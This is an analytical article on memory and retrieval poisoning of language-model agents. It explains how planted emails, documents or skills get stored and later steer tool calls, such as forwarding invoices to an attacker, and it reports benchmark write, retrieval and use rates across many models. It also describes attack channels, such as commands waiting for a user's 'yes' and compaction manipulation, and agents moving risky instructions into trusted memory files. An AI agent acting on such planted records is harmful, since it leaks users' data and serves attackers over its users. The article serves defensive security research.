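# Memory and retrieval poisoning in language-model agents: how planted content changes later actions

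## How an agent's memory and retrieved documents reach its next action

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI agents, which are programs that let a language model choose and carry out actions. An attacker gets false or harmful content into the notes an agent keeps between tasks, and the agent acts on that content in a later task, often one the attacker never sees. Retrieval poisoning does the same through documents the agent looks up but does not write, such as a company wiki or pages on the open web. Both attacks change the text the model receives before it acts, without changing its trained parameters.

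*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker emails a user and falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that follows this text may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. This happens through ordinary parts of the agent, most of which have nothing to do with security.

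### The agent loop

An agent runs a language model in a loop in which the model chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again. A tool is a function that the model can call to fetch information or to act, such as searching a mailbox, sending an email or stopping a server. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program surrounding the model first builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. If the model responds with a request to call a tool with particular arguments, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds with a message for the user instead.

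Codex resends the whole conversation with every query, including all earlier tool calls and their results, so the prompt grows at each step. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one query, counting both input and output. Bolin notes that an agent could use up this window by making hundreds of tool calls in response to a single request. Codex therefore compacts a conversation once it passes a set length, replacing the accumulated messages with a shorter list that represents them.

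### Why agents keep notes

A session is one task or conversation with its own context window, whose contents are lost when the session ends. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." This is a problem because much useful work does not fit into one session.

The usual way for an agent to keep information between sessions is a memory store, a set of saved records. The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a simple one, a directory of files that persists between conversations and in which Claude, the company's model, can create, read, edit and delete files. When a developer switches the tool on, the prompt includes an instruction to view the directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context window might be reset at any moment. For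 long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a checklist of features, and that each later session read them at the start and update the log before it ends. The agent therefore reads whatever is in those files before it starts work in each later session.

In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that larger context windows will not make external memory and retrieval unnecessary, because a larger window improves recall within a session but does not automatically carry its contents over to the next. Engineers at Anthropic add that models can become gradually less precise at finding information as the context gets longer. So even an agent with room to spare has a reason to load only the records relevant to the task, and the retriever is the component that selects them.

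### Facts, episodes and procedures

The names for kinds of agent memory come from psychology. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) traces them to Tulving, who in 1972 separated memory for particular events (episodic) from general knowledge (semantic), and to Squire's 1992 account of procedural memory, which supports skills and routines. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's long-term memory similarly. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as that the user bills in euros. Experience memory holds past actions and their results, for instance that a customer's mail server rejected an email in which the agent sent twelve invoices. Procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent can load and follow, such as how to fill in, send and log an invoice.

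Developers increasingly store procedures as explicit "skills", files that people can read and version and that different agents and models can share, according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half (2026)*. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory a higher-impact target than other kinds of memory because a stored procedure directly governs execution, while a stored fact only informs the model's reasoning.

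That ranking is plausible, but facts and procedures are harder to separate than the categories suggest. Lin and colleagues point out that a system can store both as text. For example, "The user wants invoices forwarded to this address" is worded as a fact about the user, but in practice it adds a step to the invoicing procedure.

An agent's memory can be stored as text, in a model's parameters, or in its internal numerical states. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cover all three in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* and find that explicit records, which a person can open and edit, are the most common and most studied form. The invoice attack needs only this kind of memory.

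### A store the agent writes and a corpus it only reads

Agents also search document corpora, which are collections that other people maintain, such as a company wiki, a set of manuals, or the web. The standard technique, retrieval-augmented generation, finds passages relevant to a question and places them in the prompt before the model answers.

Hu and colleagues distinguish retrieval-augmented generation, which has traditionally drawn on a static, external source for one task at a time, from agent memory, which accumulates material from the agent's own actions and their results over many tasks. They acknowledge that the distinction has blurred. Both often use the same search indexes, some newer retrieval systems let the agent decide when and what to look up, and researchers evaluate many memory systems on question-answering tasks typical of retrieval-augmented generation.

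For an attacker, a document corpus and a memory store still differ in who writes the text. Someone poisoning a corpus publishes or edits a document, and the text stays more or less as they wrote it. An attacker without direct access to a memory store must get the agent to write the record. The agent's memory writer, the model call or program that decides what to store, may then reword, shorten or drop the content. Content can also move from one to the other. If an agent reads a poisoned wiki page and saves a note about it, the note remains even if an administrator later deletes the page.

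### The retrieve-act-write cycle

Yang and colleagues put the whole process into a short notation. Number the sessions t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let M_{t-1} be the contents of the memory store before session t, and x_t the user's request in that session. The retriever, ρ, selects some of the stored text:

c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

The program joins the retrieved context c_t to the request x_t, and the agent goes to work. It takes a first action a_{t,1}, receives an observation o_{t,1} (the tool's output), takes a second action, and continues until it gives the user a response r_t. The full record of the session, which Yang and colleagues write as τ_t, is

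τ_t = (x_t, a_{t,1}, o_{t,1}, …, a_{t,K}, o_{t,K}, r_t)

where K is the number of steps the agent happened to take. When the session is over, an update operation U produces the new state of the store:

M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)

U covers whatever the particular memory system does at this point, whether it extracts facts, merges duplicates or links related notes. The observations are part of τ_t. Anything that an email, a web page or a tool returned during the session is therefore raw material for the next version of the store, and the store is what ρ searches next time. Suppose the poison arrives in the first observation of session 1. Its route to an action in session 2 is

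o_{1,1} → τ_1 → M_1 → c_2 → a_{2,k}

and every arrow in it is a normal operation of the system.

Not all deployed agents follow this schedule. Some retrieve once, at the start of a task, while others retrieve repeatedly during it. Hu and colleagues split the update into two operators, one that forms candidate memories and one that merges them into the existing store. Anthropic instructs Claude to record progress during the work, not only at the end. With a document corpus D, the retrieval step becomes c_t = ρ(D, x_t), and there is no update because the agent does not write to D. Often the search is itself a tool call, in which case the document arrives mid-session as an observation.

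### Why retrieved text can change a tool call

A language model produces text one token at a time, and it draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. A tool call is a short run of such tokens: the name of the tool, then its arguments. Write those tokens as w_1, w_2 and so on, and let h stand for everything that has happened in the session so far. The probability of a given call is then

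P(call) = p(w_1 | c_t, x_t, h) × p(w_2 | c_t, x_t, h, w_1) × …

The retrieved context c_t appears in every factor alongside the user's request. The model can therefore assign quite different probabilities to the same call in two sessions with identical requests if the retriever supplied different records. This applies to both the choice of tool and its arguments, such as the recipient of an email.

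Nothing in the arithmetic gives c_t less authority than x_t. Dash and colleagues explain that models process all their input as one flat sequence of tokens, with no structural division between instructions and data, and cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from when several share a context window. Prompts do carry some labels. Codex, for example, assigns each item a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the item should have. But the label is also input to the model, and it only helps if the model follows it.

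*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable (2025)* measures how far wording alone can change a model's choice of tools. The experiments edited tool descriptions, which are in the same prompt as everything else the model reads and need not match what the tools do. Some edits led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use a tool up to ten times as often as they did with the original description. Most of the models tested had under 10 billion parameters, and all of them predate the current generation. The result shows that text in the prompt can change tool choice, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is when the text comes from a memory store, because a tool description differs from a recalled memory. *MemMorph (2026)* studies that case by planting a handful of records instead of editing descriptions.

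### Indirect prompt injection and poisoning

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that an attacker hides in content the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Early work on prompt attacks had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, typing adversarial text into a chat box. Greshake and colleagues tested indirect injection on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, by putting instructions in a web page's HTML comments. A person reading the page would not see the instructions, but the browser's chat sidebar passed them to the model, and they steered its answers.

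The same paper contains an early demonstration, now more than three years old, of planted text passing from one session to another through memory. Greshake and colleagues built a mock chat application on GPT-4 with a simple store where the model could save and look up notes. In the first session, an injection led the model to save part of the attack text. The researchers then reset the application. It behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which brought back the injected behaviour, a pirate accent. This was a proof of concept with prepared content, and it depended on the user asking for the stored conversation, so it does not show how often such an attack would work.

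Dash and colleagues define memory poisoning as adversarial content entering through an agent's normal operation and causing malicious content to be written to memory, where it influences later sessions. A poisoned record is a stored memory or document whose content serves an attacker's aim. An attacker can plant one through an indirect prompt injection, but the record itself does not have to contain an instruction. It can contain a false statement of fact or a made-up account of what worked last time.

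### The invoice example through one full cycle

Yang and colleagues give the invoice scenario only in outline. With some details filled in, it might go like this.

On Monday the user asks the agent to summarise the morning's email (x_1). The agent is new, so its store and c_1 are both empty. The agent calls its mailbox tool (a_{1,1}), which returns several messages (o_{1,1}), one of them from the attacker. Most of that message reads like ordinary correspondence from a supplier, but in one sentence the attacker claims that the user likes outgoing invoices forwarded to a particular address, which the attacker controls. The agent writes its summary (r_1) without forwarding anything, and the user has no reason to suspect a problem.

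When the session closes, U runs over τ_1. The memory writer is meant to extract facts worth keeping, and a user preference about invoices looks like one, so it saves a record that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to that address. Unless the system also stores where each record came from, the record in M_1 doesn't show that this preference was a stranger's claim in an email.

On Tuesday the user wants help with a calendar. The retriever returns nothing about invoices, and the record has no effect on that session.

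Two weeks later, the user asks the agent to send a customer the March invoice. The retriever searches the store for records close in meaning to the request and returns the planted one. The prompt now contains the user's real request and, next to it, what appears to be the same user's standing preference. The agent can reasonably read the two together as an instruction to email the customer and forward a copy to the second address. It makes both calls, even though the attacker has done nothing since Monday and does not know that this customer exists.

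When that session ends, U runs again. The session record now shows that the agent forwarded an invoice without flagging it, and the memory writer may keep this as a past episode. The store would then hold a false fact and a true record of the agent acting on it.

The attack can fail at several points along the way. The memory writer may drop the sentence as a passing detail. The retriever may return other records about the customer and miss this one. Or the model may have the record in front of it and still send the invoice only to the customer. The chance that a particular later invoice leaks in this way is therefore a product:

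P(leak) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If each of the three were 50%, for instance, the attacker would get that invoice one time in eight.

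## How poisoned memory differs from immediate prompt injection

The false email about invoices can do damage in two ways. The agent might follow it on Monday, while the email is still in its context, and forward whatever invoice is at hand. This is immediate prompt injection, where the agent reads the planted text and takes the harmful action in the same session. With poisoned memory, the agent might save the claim and act on it two weeks later. The two cases differ in most of what matters for detecting the attack and estimating its risk.

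### Five points of difference

An immediate prompt injection can cause harm only during the session in which the agent reads it, while poisoned memory can cause harm in a later session. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, point out that the attacker need not be present when this happens. A security test that stops after the first session will therefore score some successful attacks as failures. *Bad Memory* (2026), which tested two agent systems with four models, reports that models sometimes refused to carry out a malicious instruction but still left it in their memory files, where a later session or a weaker model could pick it up. One email can cause both immediate and later harm, so MemoryDojo scores immediate and later success separately.

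During an immediate injection, the attacker's words are in the context window when the model chooses its action. If they arrived in an email, someone reading the log can find it a few lines above the tool call it caused. With poisoned memory, the email and the tool call are in different sessions' logs, and only the stored record connects them. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) notes that models usually paraphrase what they save, so the record's wording may not match the email's. A poisoned document corpus does preserve the attacker's wording, because the retriever returns the original text each time it selects it.

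The origin of saved text is also easier to lose. On Monday the email is the output of a mailbox tool, so the program running the agent can identify its source. The saved preference has no source label unless the system adds one. One test case in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) is a planted record that the user prefers no hotfixes or merges without a director's approval during a code freeze. It reads like any other preference, with nothing to show that it came from outside. Agents can make this worse when they edit their own memory files. In case studies, *Bad Memory* found that they sometimes moved risky instructions into more trusted locations while doing so.

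An immediate injection can affect several tool calls, but its effect ends with the session unless it also changes something that persists. A stored record can affect every later session that retrieves it, but often many sessions do not. *Zombie Agents* (2026) gives the example of a record planted during a shopping task, which may stay unused when the user books a flight because a retriever that matches by meaning finds little connection between the two.

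Changing an agent's later actions through poisoned memory depends on more conditions than immediate prompt injection. An immediate injection works if the agent reads the planted text and follows it, but a poisoned memory must first be stored and then retrieved. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* adds the condition that the agent's reply does not mention the new memory to the user, who could otherwise delete it.

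### The three-stage product

The product of probabilities at the end of the invoice example applies to any attack of this kind. For one planting attempt and one later task,

P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve | written) × P(use | retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Researchers estimate the factors with three rates. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the agent or its memory writer stores the planted content. The retrieval rate, in this formula, is the share of stored poisoned records that enter the context of the later task. The use rate is the share of cases with the record in context in which the agent behaves as the attacker wanted. The share of all attempts that pass through every stage is the end-to-end rate. *MemHarmBench* (2026) draws similar lines between exposure to an injected instruction, its retention in memory and its later adoption.

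Suppose N attempts lead to N_W writes, N_R retrievals and N_U harmful uses. Then

N_W/N × N_R/N_W × N_U/N_R = N_U/N

because the intermediate counts cancel. They cancel only if all three rates come from the same set of cases. When researchers measure the stages separately, the product is an estimate.

Since no factor can be greater than 1, the product can't be greater than its smallest factor. A write rate of 99% is compatible with any end-to-end rate from 0 to 99%, and a model with a lower write rate than another can have a higher end-to-end rate. Xie and colleagues built 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance, and ran them with five models on an agent resembling OpenClaw, an open-source agent with persistent memory. In the shopping cases, Llama-3.1-8B stored the planted content in 96.3% of attempts and GLM-5.1 in only 37.0%. But GLM-5.1 acted on the content every time it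 came back into context, while Llama did so 39.6% of the time. GLM-5.1's end-to-end rate was higher, at 34.6% against Llama's 28.4%.

Averaged over all models and domains, the write rate was 77.4%, the retrieval rate 86.3%, the use rate 64.6% and the end-to-end rate 41.9%. The stages failed for different reasons. Explicit refusals made up 71.3% of the write failures. In 79.4% of the retrieval failures, the agent never ran a search. Use failures most often occurred because the model kept to its existing decision criteria (52.7%). A change that fixes one problem may do nothing about the others, so a developer can learn little about what to fix from the end-to-end rate alone.

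### The sleeper memory study

Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three stages on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They call the attack "sleeper memory poisoning" because a planted record can stay unused until a relevant task comes up. The attacker controls part of a document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a web page or a code repository, but cannot read or edit the memory store and takes no part in the later sessions.

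To test whether an attack could write to an assistant's memory, the researchers assembled 700 pairs of an ordinary document and an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court filings, source code and patents. In 500 pairs, the goal concerned what the assistant says or believes, for instance that the user favours a certain brand or has a criminal conviction. In the other 200, it concerned what an agent does, such as sending backups to outside storage or loosening a security threshold. The researchers searched for one attack template that would work across documents and goals without tailoring. They counted a write as successful only if another language model judged that the saved memory kept the meaning of the attacker's goal.

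The tests used two arrangements. In the first, the assistant decides what to save and calls a memory tool. In the second, a separate memory manager reads the conversation afterwards and extracts what seems worth keeping, as the memory software Mem0 does. For goals about speech and belief, write rates ranged from 64.2% (Sonnet) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5) when the assistant wrote its own memories, and from 13.6% (Sonnet) to 86.4% (DeepSeek) with the separate manager. Goals about actions were usually harder to plant.

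External memory management lowered the write rate for every model in the main results. Pulipaka and colleagues say this is because the attack has to get past two models. The assistant must repeat the planted content in its response, and the manager must then decide to keep it. Sonnet was the hardest target by a wide margin, especially for action goals. When it managed its own memory and saved nothing, it openly refused in 61.2% of action cases, whereas the other models mostly ignored the planted text and answered the user's question.

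The write rate also depends on the setup around the model. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a setup that imitated ChatGPT's handling of documents and memories, but less in setups that imitated Claude's and Gemini's.

The researchers used 400 of the goals for the later sessions, half about speech and half about actions. They tested the speech goals in conversations of three to six turns. They tested the action goals in simulated workspaces built with OpenClaw, each containing a task, some files and a memory file that held the planted record along with ordinary ones. Half the later requests were goal-adjacent, meaning they were on the same topic as the planted record but did not reveal the goal. The other half were goal-distant, meaning they were unrelated to the record.

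The difference between goal-adjacent and goal-distant requests mattered more than the choice of model. When a language model acting as memory manager picked the records, it retrieved 94–98% of the planted action records for goal-adjacent requests and 13–18% for goal-distant ones. The use rate fell from 60–89% to 6–17%. For speech goals, retrieval fell from 90–95% to 3–8%, and use from 42–85% to 0–6%. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to "contextual assimilation". A planted record is most effective when it looks like useful background, such as a preference or a workflow rule, because the agent can then follow it and still appear to complete the user's task.

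Relevance protected the agent much less when the retriever was a search engine that ranked records by closeness in meaning. This retriever always returned a fixed number of records, 5 or 15 from a pool of 40 to 60, even if none matched well. It retrieved 98–99% of the planted action records even for unrelated requests. The researchers attribute this to a general resemblance between requests to an agent and planted operating rules, even when their topics differ.

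### Multiplying the stages

The table shows results for action goals and goal-adjacent requests. The product is the write rate under external management times the retrieval and use rates, with the memory manager as retriever. The last column is the end-to-end rate that Pulipaka and colleagues published from a separate analysis, in which they followed the same cases through all three stages.

| Model | Write rate, assistant writes | Write rate, external manager | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Product | Published end-to-end rate |
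|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% | not reported |

For the two extremes, the multiplication is

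Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.03

DeepSeek V4-Pro: 0.825 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.63

DeepSeek's product is about twenty times Sonnet's, almost entirely because its write rate is 15 times as high. Its use rate is only a third higher, and the retrieval rates are almost equal. Someone who saw only the use rates would conclude that the two models carry similar risks.

The paper's abstract reports that poisoned memories cause the attacker's intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations. This is the range in the use-rate column above, so it covers only cases where the poisoned record was retrieved, and only goal-adjacent requests. The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* on the ICML website gives the same range "among successful injections", which would mean a share of all stored records. The results table supports reading it as a share of retrieved records. The difference is small for goal-adjacent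 requests, because the retriever found nearly every record, but neither version is the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish.

The products in the table also have a weakness, because their factors come from different sets of cases. For the later sessions, the researchers asked each model directly to save the attacker's goals and used the paraphrased results, rather than relying only on memories the attack had planted. When a model refused, they substituted another model's version. Asking directly was reasonable, because the attack got Sonnet to store only 15 action records, too few to measure how it used them later. But as a result, Sonnet's 60% use rate covers many records that Sonnet would probably never have stored.

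This can bias the product if agents act most readily on the goals that are hard to plant. Data-leak goals show some sign of this pattern. They were the hardest to plant in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when those models wrote their own memories, yet all six models acted on them in later sessions more often than on any other category. Suppose half of all goals have a write rate of 90% and a use rate of 30%, the other half have 10% and 90%, and the retriever finds every record. The average write rate is 50% and the average use rate is 60%, so their product is 30%, but the true end-to-end rate is the average of 27% and 9%, or 18%.

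The published end-to-end rates avoid this problem. They run from 3.0% to 66.0%, and their similarity to the 3–63% from multiplication is partly luck. The upper ends belong to different models, since the published analysis covers Kimi-K2.6 but not DeepSeek. Sonnet's 3.0% rests on about three stored records out of 100 attempts. The agent retrieved and used all of them, so the calculation is 0.03 × 1.00 × 1.00. This matches the multiplied figure only because a lower write rate happens to offset higher retrieval and use rates.

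The two methods give 65% and 35% for GPT-5.5. In the published analysis, the model stored 79% of the planted records, compared with 46.5% under external management. The paper describes these results as using "external memory-manager retrieval", which seems to refer to the component that later selected records, not the one that wrote them. The published range therefore does not directly check the products for externally written memory.

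All these numbers are also for later tasks that are relevant to the planted record. For goal-distant requests, the published end-to-end rates for action goals ranged from 0 to 5.0%, although the researchers estimate up to 27.5% with search by meaning. If one in ten of an agent's later tasks were goal-adjacent and the rest goal-distant, Kimi-K2.6's rates of 66.0% and 3.0% would average 9.3% per task.

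On the other hand, a rate per task understates the harm one exposure can do. The agent stores the record once, and the record can then cause harm in each later task where it is relevant. With Sonnet's product of 3.1%, ten relevant tasks would lead to an average of 0.31 harmful actions per attempt, if the record stays in place and the rates don't change. But at least 94.5% of attempts would cause no harm, because the agent would never have stored the record. The harm would fall on the few users whose agents did store it, and they could be harmed repeatedly.

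The rates above come from runs without the defences the study tested. The study used simulated workspaces and had language models score the outcomes, though a smaller manual trial on live chat products also produced poisoned memories.

### Where the chain broke in 29 models

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) examines the gap between storing a malicious rule and acting on it. The study covers 29 model endpoints (models as their providers serve them to developers) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each run has four sessions. In the first, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules in a document collection and save any it finds. The collection contains a fake rule that requires the agent to forward outgoing email to an outside address. Two harmless sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email.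 The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the attacker's address in any session.

Seven endpoints sent the email in at least nine of ten runs, including GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another eleven sent it in at least one run but fewer than nine. Nearly all of these 18 endpoints stored the attacker's address in every run, so they differed mainly in what they did after storing it. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both stored the address in all ten runs, but GPT-5 sent the email in only one, while GPT-5.1 sent it in all ten.

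For seven other endpoints, the attack usually failed at the write stage. Claude Opus 4.5 never called the save tool and explicitly declined in eight of ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 saved something that mentioned the address in a minority of runs, but it was always a security warning. GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash often called the save tool but never saved the address, so a measure based on save calls would have wrongly counted these as successful writes. Another endpoint, Claude Opus 5, gave no usable result because a content filter ended its sessions before it could decide whether to save anything.

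The remaining three endpoints, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, had the attacker's address in memory in 40, 33 and 31 of 40 runs respectively, but never sent anything to it. These runs hardly tested whether the models would reject the rule when sending email, because the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no project news to put in it. Across the 120 runs, the three models sent a single email, which went to the user's team. Leong then ran a follow-up with a different request, in which the user provided the content and asked the agent to send the message. GPT-5.4 sent it to the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

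Earlier rounds of the same project produced two more misleading results of zero. In one, 21 models sent nothing to the attacker in 210 runs, but the document collection was empty, so there was no malicious rule to find. In the other, a bug in the memory tool saved only a short label instead of the rule. GPT-5.1 sent nothing in ten runs with the bug, but sent the email in all ten runs after the bug was fixed. The current version of the paper, from October 2026, replaces the results the bug affected.

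Leong also screened 18 open-weight models. Eleven stored the rule and sent the email in every run, one stored it and sent the email in half of its runs, four always stored it but never sent the email, and two never stored it. The group of four again shows that a model can store a rule without acting on it, but the task in these runs was also to write a draft, so those models may not be any safer than GPT-5.4.

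These results do not estimate how often such an attack would work in practice, because the user's first request told the agent to save what it found, two of the three documents in the collection were malicious, and the tools were simulated. With ten runs per endpoint, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. In a larger experiment on nine of the open-weight models, the agent searched the document collection again during a supposedly harmless session in 1,480 of 2,520 attack runs, so it may have read the malicious text a second time. Leong acknowledges that for the models that did this, the memory record alone cannot explain why the attack persisted.

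### The case for calling it stored prompt injection

Xie and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind are best understood as stored prompt injection. They compare these attacks to stored cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites in which someone submits malicious code, for example in a comment, and the site saves it. The attacker submits the code only once, but it runs in later visitors' browsers whenever they load the page.

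One scheme classifies prompt injections by two independent properties. The first is the route, which is direct if the text comes from user input and indirect if it comes from outside content. The second is whether the influence ends with the session or carries into another. In this scheme, "memory poisoning" describes what the attacker corrupts, and "stored injection" describes the whole path from the first session to the later action. This view has the advantage of covering more than memory stores. Workspace files, databases and the saved state of other applications can also carry the attacker's influence across sessions, so a developer who secures only the component labelled "memory" leaves the others open to attack.

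The experiments described so far mostly fit this picture. The attack template in the sleeper study is an instruction to save something, and Leong's fake compliance document contains a rule for the agent to follow. But not all poison contains an instruction. The incoming text can contain an instruction to save something, and the saved record can contain an instruction to do something. In the sleeper study, the incoming text always contains an instruction, but the saved record often doesn't. For example, a record that the user likes a certain brand contains no command. In the invoice example, both instructions may be missing, since the email only makes a claim about what the user wants.

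The best available evidence on poison that only asserts something comes from Xie and colleagues, who sorted their attacks by aim. Attacks that planted false facts had an end-to-end success rate of 73.6%, compared with 35.5% for attacks that changed the agent's actions and 6.8% for attacks on its preferences. They suggest that a model readily accepts a stored fact as background knowledge, while a stored preference has to displace criteria the model is already using. So poison that only asserts something can work well, at least when the attacker wants the agent to rely on a falsehood.

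That is not enough to show that instructions are unnecessary. The three kinds of attack differ in what counts as success as well as in wording, and getting an agent to rely on a false fact may be easier than getting it to make a particular tool call. A fact attack can also include an instruction to save the fact. A proper test would plant the same false claim with and without an instruction and compare the rates at each stage. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Pulipaka and colleagues isolate that difference in their main experiments.

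The low figure for preferences may not generalise either. In the sleeper study, planted preferences for a product or brand influenced 41.5% of responses on average, even though half the conversations were unrelated to the planted record. That study counted any detectable influence on an answer, while Xie and colleagues tested whether the agent made a different choice under set constraints.

Whether "stored prompt injection" is the right name depends on how broadly "injection" is defined. Xie and colleagues define their attack by persistent adversarial influence, which includes false facts. But they describe prompt injection in general as adversarial instructions that a model treats as directives, which may exclude the invoice email. Their broader point, that untrusted information gains authority when an agent stores it, holds under either definition. The narrower definition is a poor basis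 for defenses because a filter that looks for commands would miss the statement that a user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. To reject that record, the system would need to know whether the user ever said this.

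## How untrusted content gets written into memory

The claim in the invoice email usually loses its source label somewhere between the mailbox tool and the memory store. Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write long-term memory, and the label is lost at a different point in each. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines the record's content. For example, an explicit command determines the content of a direct write, while the model selects what to keep in an inferred write.

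### The four write channels

The only direct channel is an explicit request to remember something. The model responds by calling its memory tool, which stores roughly the words of the request. An attacker can put a similar request in a web page or an email, and the model may carry it out as if the user had typed it. If it does, the source label is lost before anything reaches the store, and most systems then save the record without checking who asked for it. In one variant, the planted text tells the agent to save a record if the user says "yes" or "sure". The agent asks the user an ordinary question and treats the user's agreement as approval for a record the user has never seen.

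The system's own instructions can also prompt a write. Developers often include a standing policy in the system prompt, such as saving relevant or important information, and OpenClaw had such a policy when Dash and colleagues examined it. The model then stores any passage it reads that it judges to fit the policy, recording it as a fact and often rewording it. The label is lost at this step because the policy covers important information regardless of who supplied it. The invoice email uses this channel, because its claim looks like a preference an assistant should remember. A fake account of a successful past task can enter memory the same way.

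In compaction, the program asks the model to summarize the whole conversation, including everything the tools returned, when the context nears its limit or the session ends. Some agents save this summary to persistent memory. Compaction prompts rarely tell the model to keep trusted and untrusted material apart, so "A supplier's email says the user wants invoices forwarded" can become "the user wants invoices forwarded". Models also tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim that appears several times in different words is more likely to survive. An attacker can also influence when compaction happens, since a long document can push the conversation over the limit while the false claim is still in it.

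In the fourth channel, the agent turns its record of a task, which contains each action it took and each result it got back, into a reusable procedure. If it notices that it has found a new workflow, recovered from an error or been corrected by the user, it may write the steps into a skill file. If a file it read during the task led it to fetch settings from an attacker's server, that fetch becomes a step in the skill. The label marking the source as untrusted is lost when the agent acts on the file, because the task record then shows the fetch as the agent's own action. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, saves such skills without inspecting them first.

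None of these channels requires the attacker to see the memory store or know which model the agent uses. For an explicit request, the attacker only needs to know that the agent follows instructions in ordinary language. For a compaction attack, the attacker needs a rough idea of the context limit, and for a skill attack, they need to know that the agent writes skills.

### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often such attacks work. It has 3,240 attack cases in six classes, with 600 in each class except the one aimed at skills, which has 240. In each case, the agent performs a task, such as reading a file or answering a Slack message, and the material it handles contains one piece of malicious content. After the session, a language model checks whether the memory store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a second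 session, the agent receives a request on a related subject, and the researchers check whether its behaviour reflects the planted instruction.

The study tested OpenClaw and Hermes with default settings, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Its "attack success" rate measures how often planted content is written to memory. Its "retrieval success" rate is the share of written records that influence the second session, so it covers retrieval and use together. The table gives both rates.

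| Attack class | Channel | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: influential, if written | Hermes: written | Hermes: influential, if written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Request to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | Request to remember | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
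| Plausible false fact | System instructions | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False account of a past task | System instructions | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Malicious step in a skill | Experience to procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The paper's headline figures are an average attack success rate of 50.46% and an average retrieval success rate of 41.05%. Each is the midpoint between the two agents' averages, and neither agent is close to it. Within each class, retrieval success is measured only on cases where the attack succeeded, so multiplying the two rates gives the end-to-end success rate. Averaged over the classes, that rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Multiplying the two headline figures instead gives 21%, which is a poor estimate for either agent.

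Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, a limit that malicious content can easily reach. It also loads its saved memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's model has to call a search tool. The agents differ most on plausible false facts, the class closest to the invoice email. Hermes stored these almost eight times as often as OpenClaw did.

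Dash and colleagues report that attacks on OpenClaw succeeded more often, on average, when they contained recognisable signs of manipulation, such as commands or repetition. This did not hold for every class of attack, since OpenClaw stored false accounts of past tasks more often than it followed explicit commands to remember something.

The benchmark tested only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers placed the malicious text directly in the prompt, in a block labelled as external data, and told the agent not to trust it. The write rates for those cases could be too low, because a real mailbox tool might give no such warning. They could also be too high, because a real agent might never open the message. The study also leaves out attackers who are themselves users, and memory that several users share.

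### Ordinary users of a shared memory

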